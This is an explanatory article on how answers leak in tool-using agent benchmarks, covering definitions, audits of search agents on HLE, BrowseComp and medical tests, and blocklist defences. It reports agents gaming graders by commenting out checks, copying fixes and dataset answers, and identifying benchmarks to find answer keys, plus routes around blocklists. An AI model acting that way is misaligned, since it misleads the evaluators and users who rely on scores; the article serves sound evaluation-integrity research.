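# How answers leak in agent benchmarks that allow tools or retrieval

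## What an agent can reach during a test, and when that counts as a leak

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks that researchers use to measure how well an AI agent works. An agent is a language model that acts in steps, calling a tool, reading the result and deciding what to do next until it gives an answer. Tools let researchers test abilities that a written exam cannot, such as repairing a software library or finding an obscure fact on the web, but they sometimes also give the agent access to the test's answers. Answer leakage occurs when the agent can obtain the answer, or enough information to give it away, in a way the benchmark was not meant to reward. A leaked answer raises the score without any matching gain in ability, which matters because developers, customers and government evaluators treat benchmark scores as evidence of what a system can do elsewhere.

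### One attempt, from question to score

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of 466 questions for general-purpose assistants, shows one attempt in full. The agent, GPT-4 with a code interpreter, receives a spreadsheet of a fast-food chain's sales and has to calculate the total food sales, excluding drinks. It writes a few lines of Python to load the file, adds up the columns for burgers, hot dogs, salads, fries and ice cream, and gives a final answer of $89,706.00 in the required format. A scoring program compares this with the stored answer, allowing for small differences in format, and marks the attempt correct. The benchmark score is the share of questions the agent gets right.

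In such an attempt, the model only produces text. Developers teach it special tokens for writing tool calls into its ordinary output (Wolfe, *Agent Evaluation*). The scaffold is the software around the model that supplies its prompts, tools and memory, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. The harness runs the whole test. It sets up the environment, starts the agent and passes the result to the grader, which may be a program, a suite of software tests or another model. The harness in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) keeps these parts separate. A scaffold only has to offer one function that takes a task and returns a response, so the same model can run under several scaffolds. The transcript is the record of everything the agent wrote, called and read.

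GAIA's grader checks only the final answer, so it would also have marked $89,706.00 correct if the agent had copied the figure from a web page. Other evidence is needed to establish success provenance, meaning where the information behind a success came from, and the benchmark's name is a poor guide to it. *AssistantBench* (Yoran, Amouyal and colleagues, 2024) collected 214 time-consuming web errands and tested several systems built on GPT-4 Turbo. A version with no web access reached an accuracy of 22.2%, compared with 11.1% for the paper's own browsing agent, mainly because the offline version answered 89.5% of the questions and the browsing agent 35.9%. Still, none of the offline version's correct answers came from browsing during the test.

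### The evaluation surface

The evaluation surface is everything through which an agent can get information during the test: the tools, the sources behind them and the rules on access. It is usually wider than the official list of tools. An agent with a command line and a network connection can search the web without a search tool by downloading pages. The surface also includes files left on the test machine by mistake and any text the scaffold adds to the prompt.

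*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark as a protocol with four parts: an environment, a flow of information, a scoring function, and a verification mechanism that supplies evidence that the agent earned its credit in the intended way. The evaluation surface includes the environment and the flow of information. Benchmarks have moved from fixed question sets towards sandboxes, containers and live feedback. Shao and colleagues point out that each gain in realism also gives the agent more to observe and influence, and someone has to check all of it.

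A network block makes a site unreachable, whereas an instruction in the prompt only forbids its use. Evaluators may also run the same benchmark under different access rules. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models as part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes one such case in *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*. Its staff were running SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. They found no clear preferred setting in the benchmark's documentation, and learned of the difference by reading transcripts that other evaluators had posted. CAISI then decided to run its coding tests fully offline. For security tests, it chose to allow package installation and a list of approved sites, since agents had good reasons to go online, such as reading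 documentation or looking up the factors of a large number in a public database. Common practice is still at an early stage, and CAISI's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on a first draft of guidance until March 31, 2026.

### The main benchmarks, by source of information

Most of the benchmarks below came with tools from the start, but HotpotQA and Humanity's Last Exam began as ordinary question-answering tests. For *Humanity's Last Exam*, Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gathered 2,500 closed-ended academic questions from nearly 1,000 experts and required every question to be "non-searchable", so that neither memory nor simple retrieval would produce the answer. Developers of search agents later ran it with search switched on.

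| Information comes from | Benchmark | Task | What the agent may reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live web | GAIA | Answer practical and scientific questions that take several steps | Open web, attached files, code |
| | BrowseComp | Find an obscure fact with a short, checkable answer | Open web |
| | Humanity's Last Exam with search | Answer expert-level academic questions | Open web; no tools in the original form |
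| | AssistantBench | Carry out web errands, such as comparing the timetables of nearby gyms | Open web |
| Fixed collections | BrowseComp-Plus | Answer questions taken from BrowseComp | Search over a fixed set of about 100,000 documents |
| | HotpotQA | Combine facts from more than one Wikipedia article | Supplied paragraphs or a fixed copy of Wikipedia |
| Code repositories | SWE-bench Verified | Fix a real past issue in an open-source library | A copy of the code and a command line; internet varies by evaluator |
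| | SWE-bench Pro | Make longer, more complex changes to real codebases | A copy of the code and a command line; internet varies by evaluator |
| Security challenges | Cybench | Exploit a system or examine files to find a secret string, the "flag" | Challenge files, target server, command line; internet varies by evaluator |
| Simulated sites, computers and services | WebArena | Complete tasks on working copies of a shop, a forum and similar sites | Those sites |
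| | OSWorld | Operate ordinary desktop applications | A virtual computer; for some tasks also the live web |
| | Terminal-Bench | Complete technical jobs at a command line | A container with files and programs, usually with internet |
| | tau-bench | Help a simulated customer, for example of an airline | The company's database through set tool calls, and its written policy |

Several of these benchmarks now have successors or variants. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) uses tau2-bench, the successor to tau-bench. BrowseComp has a Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-ZH, and there is a related 2026 benchmark for the live web, LiveBrowseComp. *Glasseek* (Pang, Su and colleagues, 2026) tests its search agents on all three. SWE-bench has a multilingual edition and a shortened one, SWE-bench Verified Mini, and Humanity's Last Exam has a rolling edition.

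These benchmarks also differ in what was published. Mialon and colleagues released 166 GAIA questions with answers and held back the answers to the other 300, which are used for the public leaderboard. Phan and colleagues published their 2,500 questions and kept a further private set to detect models that had overfitted to the public questions. Both teams also relied on the answers not appearing in plain form on the web. That may be true when an expert writes a question, but it stops being true once anyone posts the question with its answer. A private set doesn't stop an agent from finding such a copy while it works through the public set.

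Answers can still leak in a closed environment, where the agent has no web access. CAISI's examples include a code repository's own history, leftover solution files and a configuration file that contained a Cybench flag.

### Leakage, training contamination and grader gaming

A model's training data may also have included the benchmark's questions or answers. This is training contamination, and it calls for different evidence and remedies than a leak during the test. A benchmark that appears after a model's release cannot have been in its training data, but CAISI notes that an agent can still come across the solution while taking the test.

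Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named the web version of the problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination*. They define search-time contamination as an agent's search returning clues to the answer that derive from the evaluation set itself, typically a copy of the question with its answer. This is narrower than answer leakage, which also covers files on the test machine and solutions that people published for reasons unconnected with the benchmark. Pang and colleagues also distinguish leakage at test time from leakage during training, calling the first external and the second internal. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) instead treats training contamination as a special case of leakage, so figures from different audits do not always measure the same thing.

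CAISI works with a wider notion, evaluation cheating. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, define it as a model exploiting a gap between what a task should measure and how the evaluator has built it, and so solving the task in a way that "subverts the validity of the measurement". They divide it into two categories:

- Solution contamination: the model gets at information that improperly reveals the solution.
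- Grader gaming: the model exploits a flaw in the automated scoring and earns a high score without doing what the task was meant to require.

CAISI found one example of a leak and one of grader gaming when it reviewed its own transcripts from SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's o3 downloaded a newer version of the library it was supposed to repair and read how someone else had fixed the fault. This was a leak because o3 learned the right fix. OpenAI's o4-mini gamed the grader by commenting out a check in the code that failed under certain conditions, which didn't teach it the right fix. The same distinction applies to harder cases that involve the grader's own files. An agent that reads the stored answer and submits it has used a leak, but one that rewrites the stored answer to match its own has gamed the grader.

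Solution contamination largely overlaps with answer leakage, but CAISI uses the term only when an agent has solved a task with the improper information. Leakage exists as soon as an agent can reach the answer, even if none has found it yet.

Answers can leak without bad faith by the agent. NIST's *Background* to the CAISI study states that the evaluator's intent decides what counts as cheating, and that the model need not have broken a stated rule or understood that it was doing anything wrong. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), instead defines cheating by the action, as doing something out of scope or explicitly forbidden to reach a goal by a shortcut. The two definitions usually agree, but they can differ when an agent that is allowed to search finds the answer. It may have broken no rule and stayed within its scope, but the score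 is still wrong. Shao and colleagues likewise observe that ordinary searching, caching and file access can comply with every rule and still invalidate the measurement. CAISI's definition is therefore more useful for studying leakage, while AISI's is suited to assessing whether a model will stay within its limits when someone relies on it.

### Exposure, use and dependence

Suppose a benchmark asks what year a certain footbridge opened, and someone has posted the benchmark's questions and answers on a public site. If the agent searches for the bridge and the posted copy appears in the results, that counts as exposure, whether or not the agent opens the page. It counts as use if the agent opens the page and submits the year it finds there. Dependence means that the agent would have failed with the page blocked. If it would have found the same year elsewhere, such as in a local newspaper, the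 leak made no difference to the score.

The distinction matters when correcting a score. Suppose that, out of 100 such questions, the posted copy turns up for 10, and the agent takes the answer for 6, including 2 it would otherwise have failed. The score is then 2 points too high. Subtracting 6 or 10 points would penalize the agent for questions it could answer without the copy.

The scheme follows a chain that Shao and colleagues call expose, exploit, mislead. The protocol makes a shortcut available, the agent takes it, and the resulting score overstates the ability in question. They measure the overstatement as a gap,

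$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}},$$

where $S_{\text{exploit}}$ is the score with the shortcut and $S_{\text{intended}}$ the score on the same tasks without it. In the footbridge example $G$ is 0.02. Calculating it takes a comparison, such as a second run with the shortcut removed, and where none exists Shao and colleagues report the shortcut without putting a number on its effect. Their audit clears a run in which the agent read a hidden file but made no use of it in what it submitted. It also allows for a misleading score without any exploiting at all, as when a faulty grader gives full credit to an empty submission.

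Other researchers classify leaks in ways that only partly match this chain. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* uses a scale from 0 to 3. Grade 1 means that the agent could reach unintended content of doubtful value, grade 2 that it could reach clearly disallowed content that was not enough to pass the task, and grade 3 that the leak was "impactful". The difference between grades 2 and 3 is therefore whether the leaked material was sufficient for success. Dependence means that the material was necessary, which is rarely clear from a transcript because it doesn't show what an agent that copied an answer would have done without it. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (2026) sorts leaks by content, from information about the benchmark, through the context of the question, to the explicit answer. *CheatBench* (2026), which plants temptations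 to see whether agents take them, draws the line between exposure and use. An agent may explore its workspace and find a lead to the answer, but it cheats only if it then uses that lead, for example by deliberately reading the answer file.

### When looking things up is the skill

The definition of leakage covers routes that the benchmark "did not mean to reward", and people disagree about which routes those are. If a benchmark tests the ability to find information, it may seem odd to fault an agent for finding the answer.

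One argument for letting agents look up answers is that people who want a fact or a working program are glad if the assistant finds that someone has already published it. Pang and colleagues, who build filters against leaks, accept that opening benchmark material may be fine in everyday use. A test that forbids lookup can also understate what an agent can do. The essay *thoughts on causal isolation of ai evaluation benchmarks* objects that with the internet off, evaluators no longer measure what a state-of-the-art system can do, and that censoring particular content in the browser is complicated and prone to error. CAISI concedes that for some tasks full internet access is necessary, or is the most realistic way to find the upper limit of a model's ability. *CTFusion* (2026) treats web search as a basic part of how people solve capture-the-flag challenges, the hacking puzzles that make up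 Cybench, and so does not count searching in itself as cheating.

Finding an answer key is different from finding an answer. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes browsing agents that found a dataset, noted in their reasoning that it was "a benchmark for testing AI systems", and copied the answers. Such a key is online only because the benchmark exists, so the skill of finding it is no use outside the benchmark, where users' new questions have no answer key. NIST calls this a failure of external validity, meaning that the result will not carry over to other settings. It adds that a loophole unfairly penalises models that keep to the spirit of the instructions.

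This reply is strong for web questions but weaker for software and security, where the published solution is often useful outside the benchmark. The fix that o3 downloaded was a real library update, and a programmer with that fault would be right to install it. CAISI answers that the benchmark represents a situation in which nobody has solved the problem yet, so a real agent could not look up the solution. That answer is sound if the score is supposed to show that the agent can repair new faults, but not if the claim is only that the agent can get known faults repaired by whatever means. *CTFusion* draws a similar line for searching, which it accepts as part of the work. It counts relying on a write-up of the same challenge as cheating, because a write-up usually explains the key steps.

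So whether access counts as a leak depends on what capability the score is supposed to demonstrate. Shao and colleagues found that agents on Frontier Science, a set of research problems, located the paper behind a problem and copied its solution. The benchmark was meant to test independent derivation, so this counts as a leak, though it would be a good performance on a test of literature search. On Humanity's Last Exam, Han and colleagues report that the best scores in August 2025 were 25.4% without tools, from Grok 4, and 50.7% with web search, from Grok 4 Heavy. The score without tools is evidence of what a model knows and can work out, while the score with search also reflects skill at searching and any answers the search found, and these contributions can't be separated from the score alone.

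Han and colleagues recommend testing search agents on benchmarks built for information seeking, such as BrowseComp. These benchmarks are closer to the ability being claimed, but some lookups on them are still unfair. BrowseComp is supposed to measure persistence in assembling scattered evidence, and an agent that finds the question and answer on one page has skipped that work. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* describes the standard distinction in measurement theory between reliability, which is agreement under the same conditions, and construct validity, which is agreement with what the measure is meant to capture. An agent that finds the same answer key every time will produce a very reliable score, so repeating the test would not reveal the fault.

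Evaluators can decide beforehand what they will claim and write the rules to match. CAISI did this for CVE-Bench, in which agents must attack a server through a specified known vulnerability. The old prompt limited agents to the material provided and forbade them to look up more about the vulnerability. Human researchers routinely download the source code of the software they study, so the new prompt allows that but forbids looking up detailed analyses of the vulnerability or ready-made code that exploits it.

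## Live web search: finding the test questions and answers online

Benchmark makers usually publish their questions and answers on a dataset host such as Hugging Face so that other researchers can run the test, but this can also let an agent with web search find them. Some makers require users to get permission before downloading the dataset, as with Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. This restriction, called gating, fails once anyone with access uploads an open copy. Han and colleagues came across many such copies. Some uploaders had removed the canary string, a unique piece of text that dataset makers insert so that AI developers can recognise the data and keep it out of training.

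The questions also spread beyond dataset hosts. Pang and colleagues, who studied search agents working on BrowseComp, found answers in research papers that discussed individual questions, in a GitHub issue where someone had reported a misspelt surname in the answer key, and in published logs of other agents' attempts. A log can be more useful to an agent than the answer key, because it may also contain the searches and evidence that led to the answer. Han and colleagues had warned in 2025 that released search logs could spread benchmark data, but they also recommended releasing complete logs so that outsiders could look for leaks, and they published their own.

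Once a copy is online, an agent usually reaches it in two steps. A search tool returns a ranked list of links with short extracts, and another tool opens a chosen page and passes its text, or a summary, to the model. Sometimes the extract alone reveals the answer. In one BrowseComp attempt that Pang and colleagues describe, the search results displayed the dataset record containing the answer, although the agent had already found the same dates in independent sources. In other cases the agent clearly copies the answer. Perplexity's Sonar Deep Research worked out a wrong answer to an HLE question, compared it with the correct one in an open copy of the dataset, and submitted the copied answer.

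Before settling on HLE's final 2,500 questions in April 2025, Phan and colleagues picked out questions that a model got right with search tools and wrong without them, checked these by hand, and dropped any that were easy to find on the web. This check could not catch copies that people uploaded later.

### Perplexity's agents and the copies on Hugging Face

Han and colleagues at the data company Scale AI measured how often agents reached such copies. Between mid-May and mid-June 2025, they ran three of Perplexity's search agents on HLE, GPQA and SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. They ran GPQA four times to reduce noise. They chose Perplexity because its interface lets users block sites, allow only certain sites or restrict results by date. They also tried agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but these almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their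 search tools could not read the site's dataset previews. The rates below therefore depend as much on Perplexity's search system as on the benchmarks.

Their detector marked an attempt as contaminated if any retrieved URL contained both "huggingface" and the benchmark's name. It could not detect copies on other sites or under other names, and it did not check whether the page contained the question being attempted. For HLE, it searched for the letters "hle", which also occur in unrelated words such as "athlete".

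| Share of attempts with a Hugging Face copy among the sources | Sonar Pro | Sonar Reasoning Pro | Sonar Deep Research |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE | 3.36% | 3.44% | 3.36% |
| SimpleQA | 1.20% | 1.11% | 0.99% |
| GPQA | 2.34% | 1.90% | 4.15% |

Han and colleagues summarise this as about 3% of questions. That fits HLE and is close to the 2.8% for the three agents together on GPQA, but the figure for SimpleQA is 1.1%.

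On HLE, the agents did better on the contaminated questions than on the rest, by over 10 percentage points for Sonar Pro and 20 for Sonar Deep Research. On SimpleQA, Sonar Pro and Sonar Reasoning Pro got every contaminated question right, about 7 points above their accuracy on the other questions. Each had around 50 contaminated questions, so the difference was not statistically significant. On GPQA, the agents did no better on the contaminated questions, and in some cases did slightly worse.

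The contaminated questions might have been easier, so Han and colleagues ran the same questions again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy fell by "approximately 15%". They almost certainly mean percentage points, because their chart plots the difference between two accuracies. The workshop version of their paper gives no number for this drop. It mentions a difference of up to 20% on HLE, but that matches Sonar Deep Research's gap between contaminated and other questions, so it is a different comparison.

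The effect on the whole score is the share of exposed questions multiplied by the change in accuracy on them, so it is much smaller than either number. With 3.4% of questions exposed and a 15-point drop, an HLE score would be too high by about half a point. That would not have closed the 2.2% gap between OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which Han and colleagues cite to argue that 3% can be decisive on a benchmark. Their 3% is the rate of exposure, not the change in score. Their broader worry, that nobody can rule out larger effects without checking, is better founded.

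They then ran the full benchmarks under different search filters. With search on, Sonar Deep Research scored roughly three times as high as it did offline on HLE and more than twice as high on SimpleQA, while GPQA scores hardly changed. Blocking Hugging Face removed only a small part of the gain. Limiting the search to pages from before the benchmark's release lowered scores more, especially for Sonar Deep Research on HLE, but scores stayed well above those without search.

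Han and colleagues take the effect of the date limit as a hint that later pages, such as copies and commentary, contribute to the scores. This is a reasonable guess, but newer pages also include legitimate sources that explain the subject better. Perplexity's date filter also relies on each page's metadata and may let pages through when the date is missing.

### Three levels of leak on medical benchmarks

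An address on Hugging Face doesn't show whether the agent saw the answer, and a detector that knows only one site will miss the others. Wang, Zhang and colleagues set out to fix both problems in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*. They distinguish three kinds of leak by what the agent has retrieved:

- Benchmark metadata leakage: the search results include a link that points to the benchmark, for instance a page with its name in the address. The agent has not opened anything yet.
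- Question-context leakage: a retrieved page contains the wording of the question, or the passage from which someone wrote it, but not the answer.
- Explicit answer leakage: a retrieved page contains the question together with its correct answer.

Wang and colleagues detect metadata leaks by comparing each web address with a list of patterns. The list covers Hugging Face datasets, GitHub, exam-preparation and homework sites, and the benchmarks' names, as well as ordinary words such as "quiz", "question" and "test". It therefore flags many harmless pages, possibly including pages about testosterone, because the word contains "test". Wang and colleagues treat a match as a sign that the agent is looking for the benchmark. This inference is too strong, since an agent that searches for a list of symptoms may get a quiz page in its results without looking for one.

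For context leaks they find the longest unbroken run of text that the page and the question have in common, and divide its length by that of the question:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{\text{length of the longest common substring}}{\text{length of the question}}$$

A page that repeats 240 characters in a row from a 300-character question has an overlap of 0.8. The overlap doesn't show whether the page also gives the answer, so the researchers use the detector for explicit leaks to remove cases where it does.

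That detector is a language model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, which receives the question, the correct answer and the retrieved text. It reports a leak only if the text repeats long stretches of the question word for word and pairs them with the answer. It does not count similar cases with a different patient age or laboratory value, or clinical guidelines from which the agent could deduce the answer. People reviewed the flagged cases on MedQA and confirmed about 95% of them. They also labelled everything by hand for 160 Medbullets questions. In that sample, every leak the detector reported was real, and it found 83.3% of the real leaks. The 83.3% figure is unreliable because the detector flagged only ten turns in all of Medbullets, so the sample can have contained at most a dozen real leaks.

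The main tests ran Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba whose searches and reasoning are fully visible, on 6,803 questions from six benchmarks. MedQA and Medbullets contain questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, MedMCQA comes from Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medicine, and MedXpertQA draws on specialist board exams. The other two are the medical part of MMLU, a general test, and 149 checked biology and chemistry questions from HLE.

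| Benchmark | Accuracy, search off | Accuracy, search on | Search on, no metadata leak | Search on, metadata leak | Correct answers after an explicit leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 89.0% | 91.3% | 92.8% | 88.0% | 33 of 34 |
| MedMCQA | 72.5% | 87.3% | 90.2% | 86.1% | 481 of 507 |
| MMLU, medical | 92.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% | 95.7% | 41 of 42 |
| MedXpertQA | 28.5% | 40.6% | 37.6% | 45.0% | 17 of 23 |
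| HLE, 149 questions | 15.4% | 24.8% | 20.8% | 29.2% | 3 of 3 |
| Medbullets | 73.2% | 76.2% | 74.4% | 80.0% | 8 of 9 |

Explicit leaks affected 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, 8% in MMLU and 3% or less in the other four benchmarks. MedMCQA is an older benchmark, and its exam questions circulate on preparation sites and forums. Many of those pages probably weren't copied from the benchmark, since students were sharing the questions anyway. Such pages may fall outside Han and colleagues' narrower definition, but they affect the score in the same way as pages copied from the benchmark.

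Wang and colleagues report that when the agent had an explicit leak, meaning the answer was on the page, it answered over 95% of questions correctly regardless of difficulty. On MedXpertQA, however, accuracy in these cases was 74%.

The same figures give a rough idea of how much of search's benefit came from leaks. On MedXpertQA, search added 12 points, but explicit leaks affected fewer than 1% of the questions, so they could explain less than one of those points. On MedMCQA, leaks account for about 5 of the 15 points that search added, if the agent would otherwise have answered the 507 leaked questions at its offline rate of 72.5%. This assumes that the leaked questions were of average difficulty, which nobody has checked. The detector may also have missed some leaks.

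### How quickly a leaked answer changes the outcome

Tongyi's transcripts also show what the agent would have answered at each turn. On MedQA, its provisional answer was correct in 8% of cases just before an explicit leak and 90% just after. On MedMCQA, the figure rose from 19% to 79%. Part of the jump is an artefact, because Wang and colleagues count a turn with no answer as wrong, and an agent often hasn't given one mid-search. Some websites also list the answer options in a different order from the benchmark, which could lead the agent to choose the wrong letter at first and correct itself a turn or two later.

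To study timing, they used survival analysis, a family of methods that medical researchers use to study how long it takes for an event such as a relapse to occur. Here time is the number of turns and the event is the agent's first correct answer. The model they fitted, a Cox proportional hazards model, is

$$h(t) = h_0(t)\, e^{\,b_M M(t) + b_C C(t) + b_A A(t)}.$$

The hazard $h(t)$ is the chance that the agent reaches a correct answer at turn $t$ if it has not done so before, and $h_0(t)$ is that chance with no leak. $M$, $C$ and $A$ stand for metadata, context and explicit answer leaks, and each changes from 0 to 1 once that kind of leak has occurred. Each kind of leak has its own coefficient $b$ and multiplies the hazard by $e^{b}$, the hazard ratio. A ratio of 2 means that the leak doubles the agent's chance of reaching a correct answer at any given turn.

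For explicit leaks, the ratio ranged from 2.2 on Medbullets to 8.9 on the HLE questions. The HLE ratio is very uncertain because it comes from five turns, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 2.5 to 32. On MedQA, which had more cases, the ratio was 4.2. Context leaks had no consistent effect. For metadata leaks, the ratio was below 1 on five of the six benchmarks, which would mean that seeing a link to the benchmark made a correct answer less likely.

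Wang and colleagues also tracked what happened after the first metadata leak, using Kaplan–Meier curves, which show the share of cases where an event has not yet occurred. An explicit leak was more likely to follow than a context leak, especially on MMLU and MedMCQA. On the four benchmarks with a clear result, an agent that had already encountered a context leak was 2.5 to 6.7 times as likely to encounter an explicit leak later. An auditor could therefore treat a suspicious link as an early warning, even though it doesn't show that the agent gained anything.

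Commercial agents reveal less of their work, so for these the researchers compared the pages each agent visited with the questions, then checked by hand. Testing was expensive ($200 for Google's Gemini Deep Research alone), so they used only the first 100 MedQA questions. Gemini visited a page with both the question and its answer for 60 of them. Tongyi did so for under 3% of MedQA, so the leak rate depends heavily on the agent and its search engine. Yet Gemini scored 99% with search and 97% without, so the leaks can hardly have corrected more than the three answers it got wrong offline.

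Step Deep Research, another commercial agent, had nine leaks and gained one point from search. Valyu, which searches curated sources such as the medical literature database PubMed, had none. The researchers then gave Valyu questions from PubMedQA, a benchmark built from PubMed abstracts, and found leaks for 65 of 100 questions according to their appendix, or 78% according to their main text. Restricting a search engine to certain sources therefore gives no protection if those sources include the material used to write the benchmark. These leaks may not be unfair, however, because PubMedQA normally supplies the abstract with the question, so finding it may give the agent only what the test meant it to have.

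### Why exposed questions can score lower

Tongyi scored lower on questions with a metadata leak than on the others in MedQA (by 5 points) and MedMCQA (by 4 points), but higher in the other four benchmarks. These differences would measure the effect of leaks only if the groups being compared were equally hard. Wang and colleagues assume that they are, but this is probably wrong, because the agent searches for longer on hard questions and each extra search is another chance to bring up a suspicious link.

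A made-up example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose every turn has a 10% chance of producing a suspicious link, which is about the rate on MedQA, and these links have no influence on the answers. The test has 100 easy questions, which take 3 turns each and which the agent gets right 90% of the time, and 100 hard ones, which take 15 turns each and which it gets right half the time. The chance of at least one suspicious link is $1 - 0.9^{3} = 27\%$ for an easy question and $1 - 0.9^{15} = 79\%$ for a hard one. The exposed group then has 27 easy and 79 hard questions and scores 60%, while the unexposed group has 73 easy and 21 hard questions and scores 81%. This 21-point gap comes entirely from the different mix of easy and hard questions in the two groups.

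The counts from the six benchmarks fit this explanation. Tongyi took an average of 6.2 turns per question on MMLU and 15.9 on MedMCQA, and the share of questions with a metadata leak was 30% on MMLU and 74% on MedMCQA. All six benchmarks rank in the same order on both measures. The same bias probably explains the hazard ratios below 1, because the Cox model adjusts for the other kinds of leak but not for a question's difficulty.

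Simple comparisons can also overstate the effect of leaks. A question that people have copied widely is easier to find and more likely to be in a model's training data, so the model may get it right with or without a search. Wang and colleagues report that contamination inflates scores by up to 4% on the HLE questions. This matches the difference between Tongyi's accuracy on all 149 questions, 24.8%, and its accuracy on those without a metadata leak, 20.8%. But the agent saw an explicit answer for only three of the 149. Even if it would have failed all three otherwise, the detected answers raised its score by about 2 points at most. The rest of the difference may come from how the questions divide into groups.

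Han and colleagues had the same problem on GPQA, where accuracy was no higher on contaminated questions than on the others. When they reran the contaminated questions with Hugging Face blocked, Sonar Deep Research's accuracy fell, so the copies there had been helping it. Using the same questions with and without the leak rules out differences in difficulty, but a careful test also has to allow for variation between runs.

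### Blocking the pages that carry answers

Most evaluators who keep the live web rely on a blocklist of addresses that the agent's search and fetch tools will not return. To test how much difference a blocklist makes, Pang and colleagues ran five agents on BrowseComp with and without safeguards that filtered web pages and restricted access to local files. They counted an attempt as leaked if a pattern match flagged a search or page request and a judge model confirmed that the returned text closely matched the question.

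| Agent | Attempts with a leak | Accuracy on these, unprotected | Accuracy on these, protected | Whole benchmark, unprotected | Whole benchmark, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% | 51.9% | 71.3% | 70.8% |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% | 76.2% | 64.2% | 64.1% |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% | 75.4% | 70.2% | 69.6% |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% | 62.2% | 68.6% | 65.9% |
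| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% | 46.5% | 63.4% | 58.3% |

Every agent still solved many of the leaked questions with the safeguards on. Agents-A1 lost about half of its correct answers on these questions and 5.1 points overall, while Apodex-mini lost almost nothing. The five agents kept the same order after the correction, but Pang and colleagues' own agent, Glasseeker-9B, moved ahead of Agents-A1 at 61.6%.

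The system card for Claude Opus 5, a report that Anthropic published with the model in July 2026, contains the company's complete blocklist for HLE. The software converts each page's address to lower case, removes the slashes and blocks the page if what is left contains any of some 50 patterns. The list covers Hugging Face and one of its mirrors, the Chinese dataset host ModelScope, several homework sites, research papers, posts on X and Medium, a discussion on Hacker News and a page on the shopping site AliExpress. Most of these would be hard to guess in advance. Lists like this probably grow as people read transcripts and find out where an agent got its answer, in which case each new source has already affected at least one run by the time it is added.

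The later list in Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 has more than 70 patterns. It adds six more mirrors of Hugging Face and blocks seven domains of a web archive, while the July list had a single archived page. It also covers code-search sites and services that fetch a page on the user's behalf, such as Google's translation proxy. That proxy replaces the dots in the original domain with hyphens, so a pattern containing a dot no longer matches. The later list omits some July entries, including the identifier of HLE's paper. Scores from the two system cards therefore come from slightly different tests.

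Listing every page to block by hand is feasible only for a small benchmark. *ResearchGym* (2026), which gives agents research problems taken from published AI papers, blocked 160 addresses for five tasks. Only 57 were on the preprint server arXiv, and 31 were mirrors or archives. At 32 addresses per task, a blocklist for HLE would need 80,000.

Some evaluators also filter by content, which catches copies at addresses that nobody has listed. For BrowseComp, Anthropic also blocks any search result or page whose text contains the benchmark's name. That removes most papers and logs that discuss the test, but not a forum post that repeats a question without naming its source. *Search2Skill* (2026) describes a page-opening tool that discards any page containing the original question text. This catches such a forum post but would miss a translation or a paraphrase. Either filter is of little use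 if it covers only opened pages and the answer already appears in the search results.

A filter also blocks leaks only through the tools it applies to. In the experiments for *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), the researchers switched off web search in the settings of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, but later found that a second search tool was still available through a different server. Agents had tried to call it in 15 of 8,424 runs. The researchers disabled the tool and excluded all five blocks of runs that contained an attempt, whether or not the search had worked.

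Because no blocklist is complete, some evaluators also check the transcripts afterwards. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a test in which agents build their own systems for processing large datasets, blocks pages that contain the test labels, as well as models trained on those labels. It also had another model audit all 60 runs for anything the blocklist had missed. For its multi-agent BrowseComp runs, Anthropic scanned the transcripts for leaks and counted every flagged answer as wrong. This cautious rule probably makes the score too low, since Pang and colleagues' agents could still answer between 46% and 76% of their leaked questions without the leak. Han and colleagues recommend combining several imperfect filters with audits, and publishing the filters with the scores.

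Blocking also removes legitimate material. Hugging Face hosts documentation and research data as well as benchmarks, GitHub holds the manuals for many programs, and a web archive may have the only surviving copy of an old page. Blocking Hugging Face probably removes little that is useful for HLE and SimpleQA. When Han and colleagues restricted Perplexity's agents to that site, the agents scored far lower than those that could search the web as it was before the benchmark's release, so the site seems to hold little of the ordinary evidence these questions need. It might hold more for questions about machine learning.

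Cutting off the web altogether takes more away from the agent. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* (2026) did this in tests of software repair, so the agent could not open the images or discussions linked in some bug reports. The researchers accepted this loss because they considered the risk of leaks more serious. A benchmark for search agents needs something to search, but its makers can replace the live web with a fixed collection of documents.

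## Agents that identify the test and look for its answer key

Blocklists mainly protect against leaks an agent comes across while researching a question. But an agent may also suspect the question comes from a test, work out which one, and go looking for the answers. The best-documented cases come from BrowseComp, even though its makers publish the answers only in encrypted form.

### How BrowseComp hides its answers

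OpenAI released BrowseComp in 2025 to test how well agents can find obscure facts on the web. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (2025) explains that people wrote BrowseComp's 1,266 questions, on subjects including history, science, politics and entertainment. Each question had to be hard to solve but have a short answer that was easy to check. BrowseComp's makers also confirmed that ChatGPT, with or without browsing, and an early version of OpenAI's Deep Research agent could not solve the questions.

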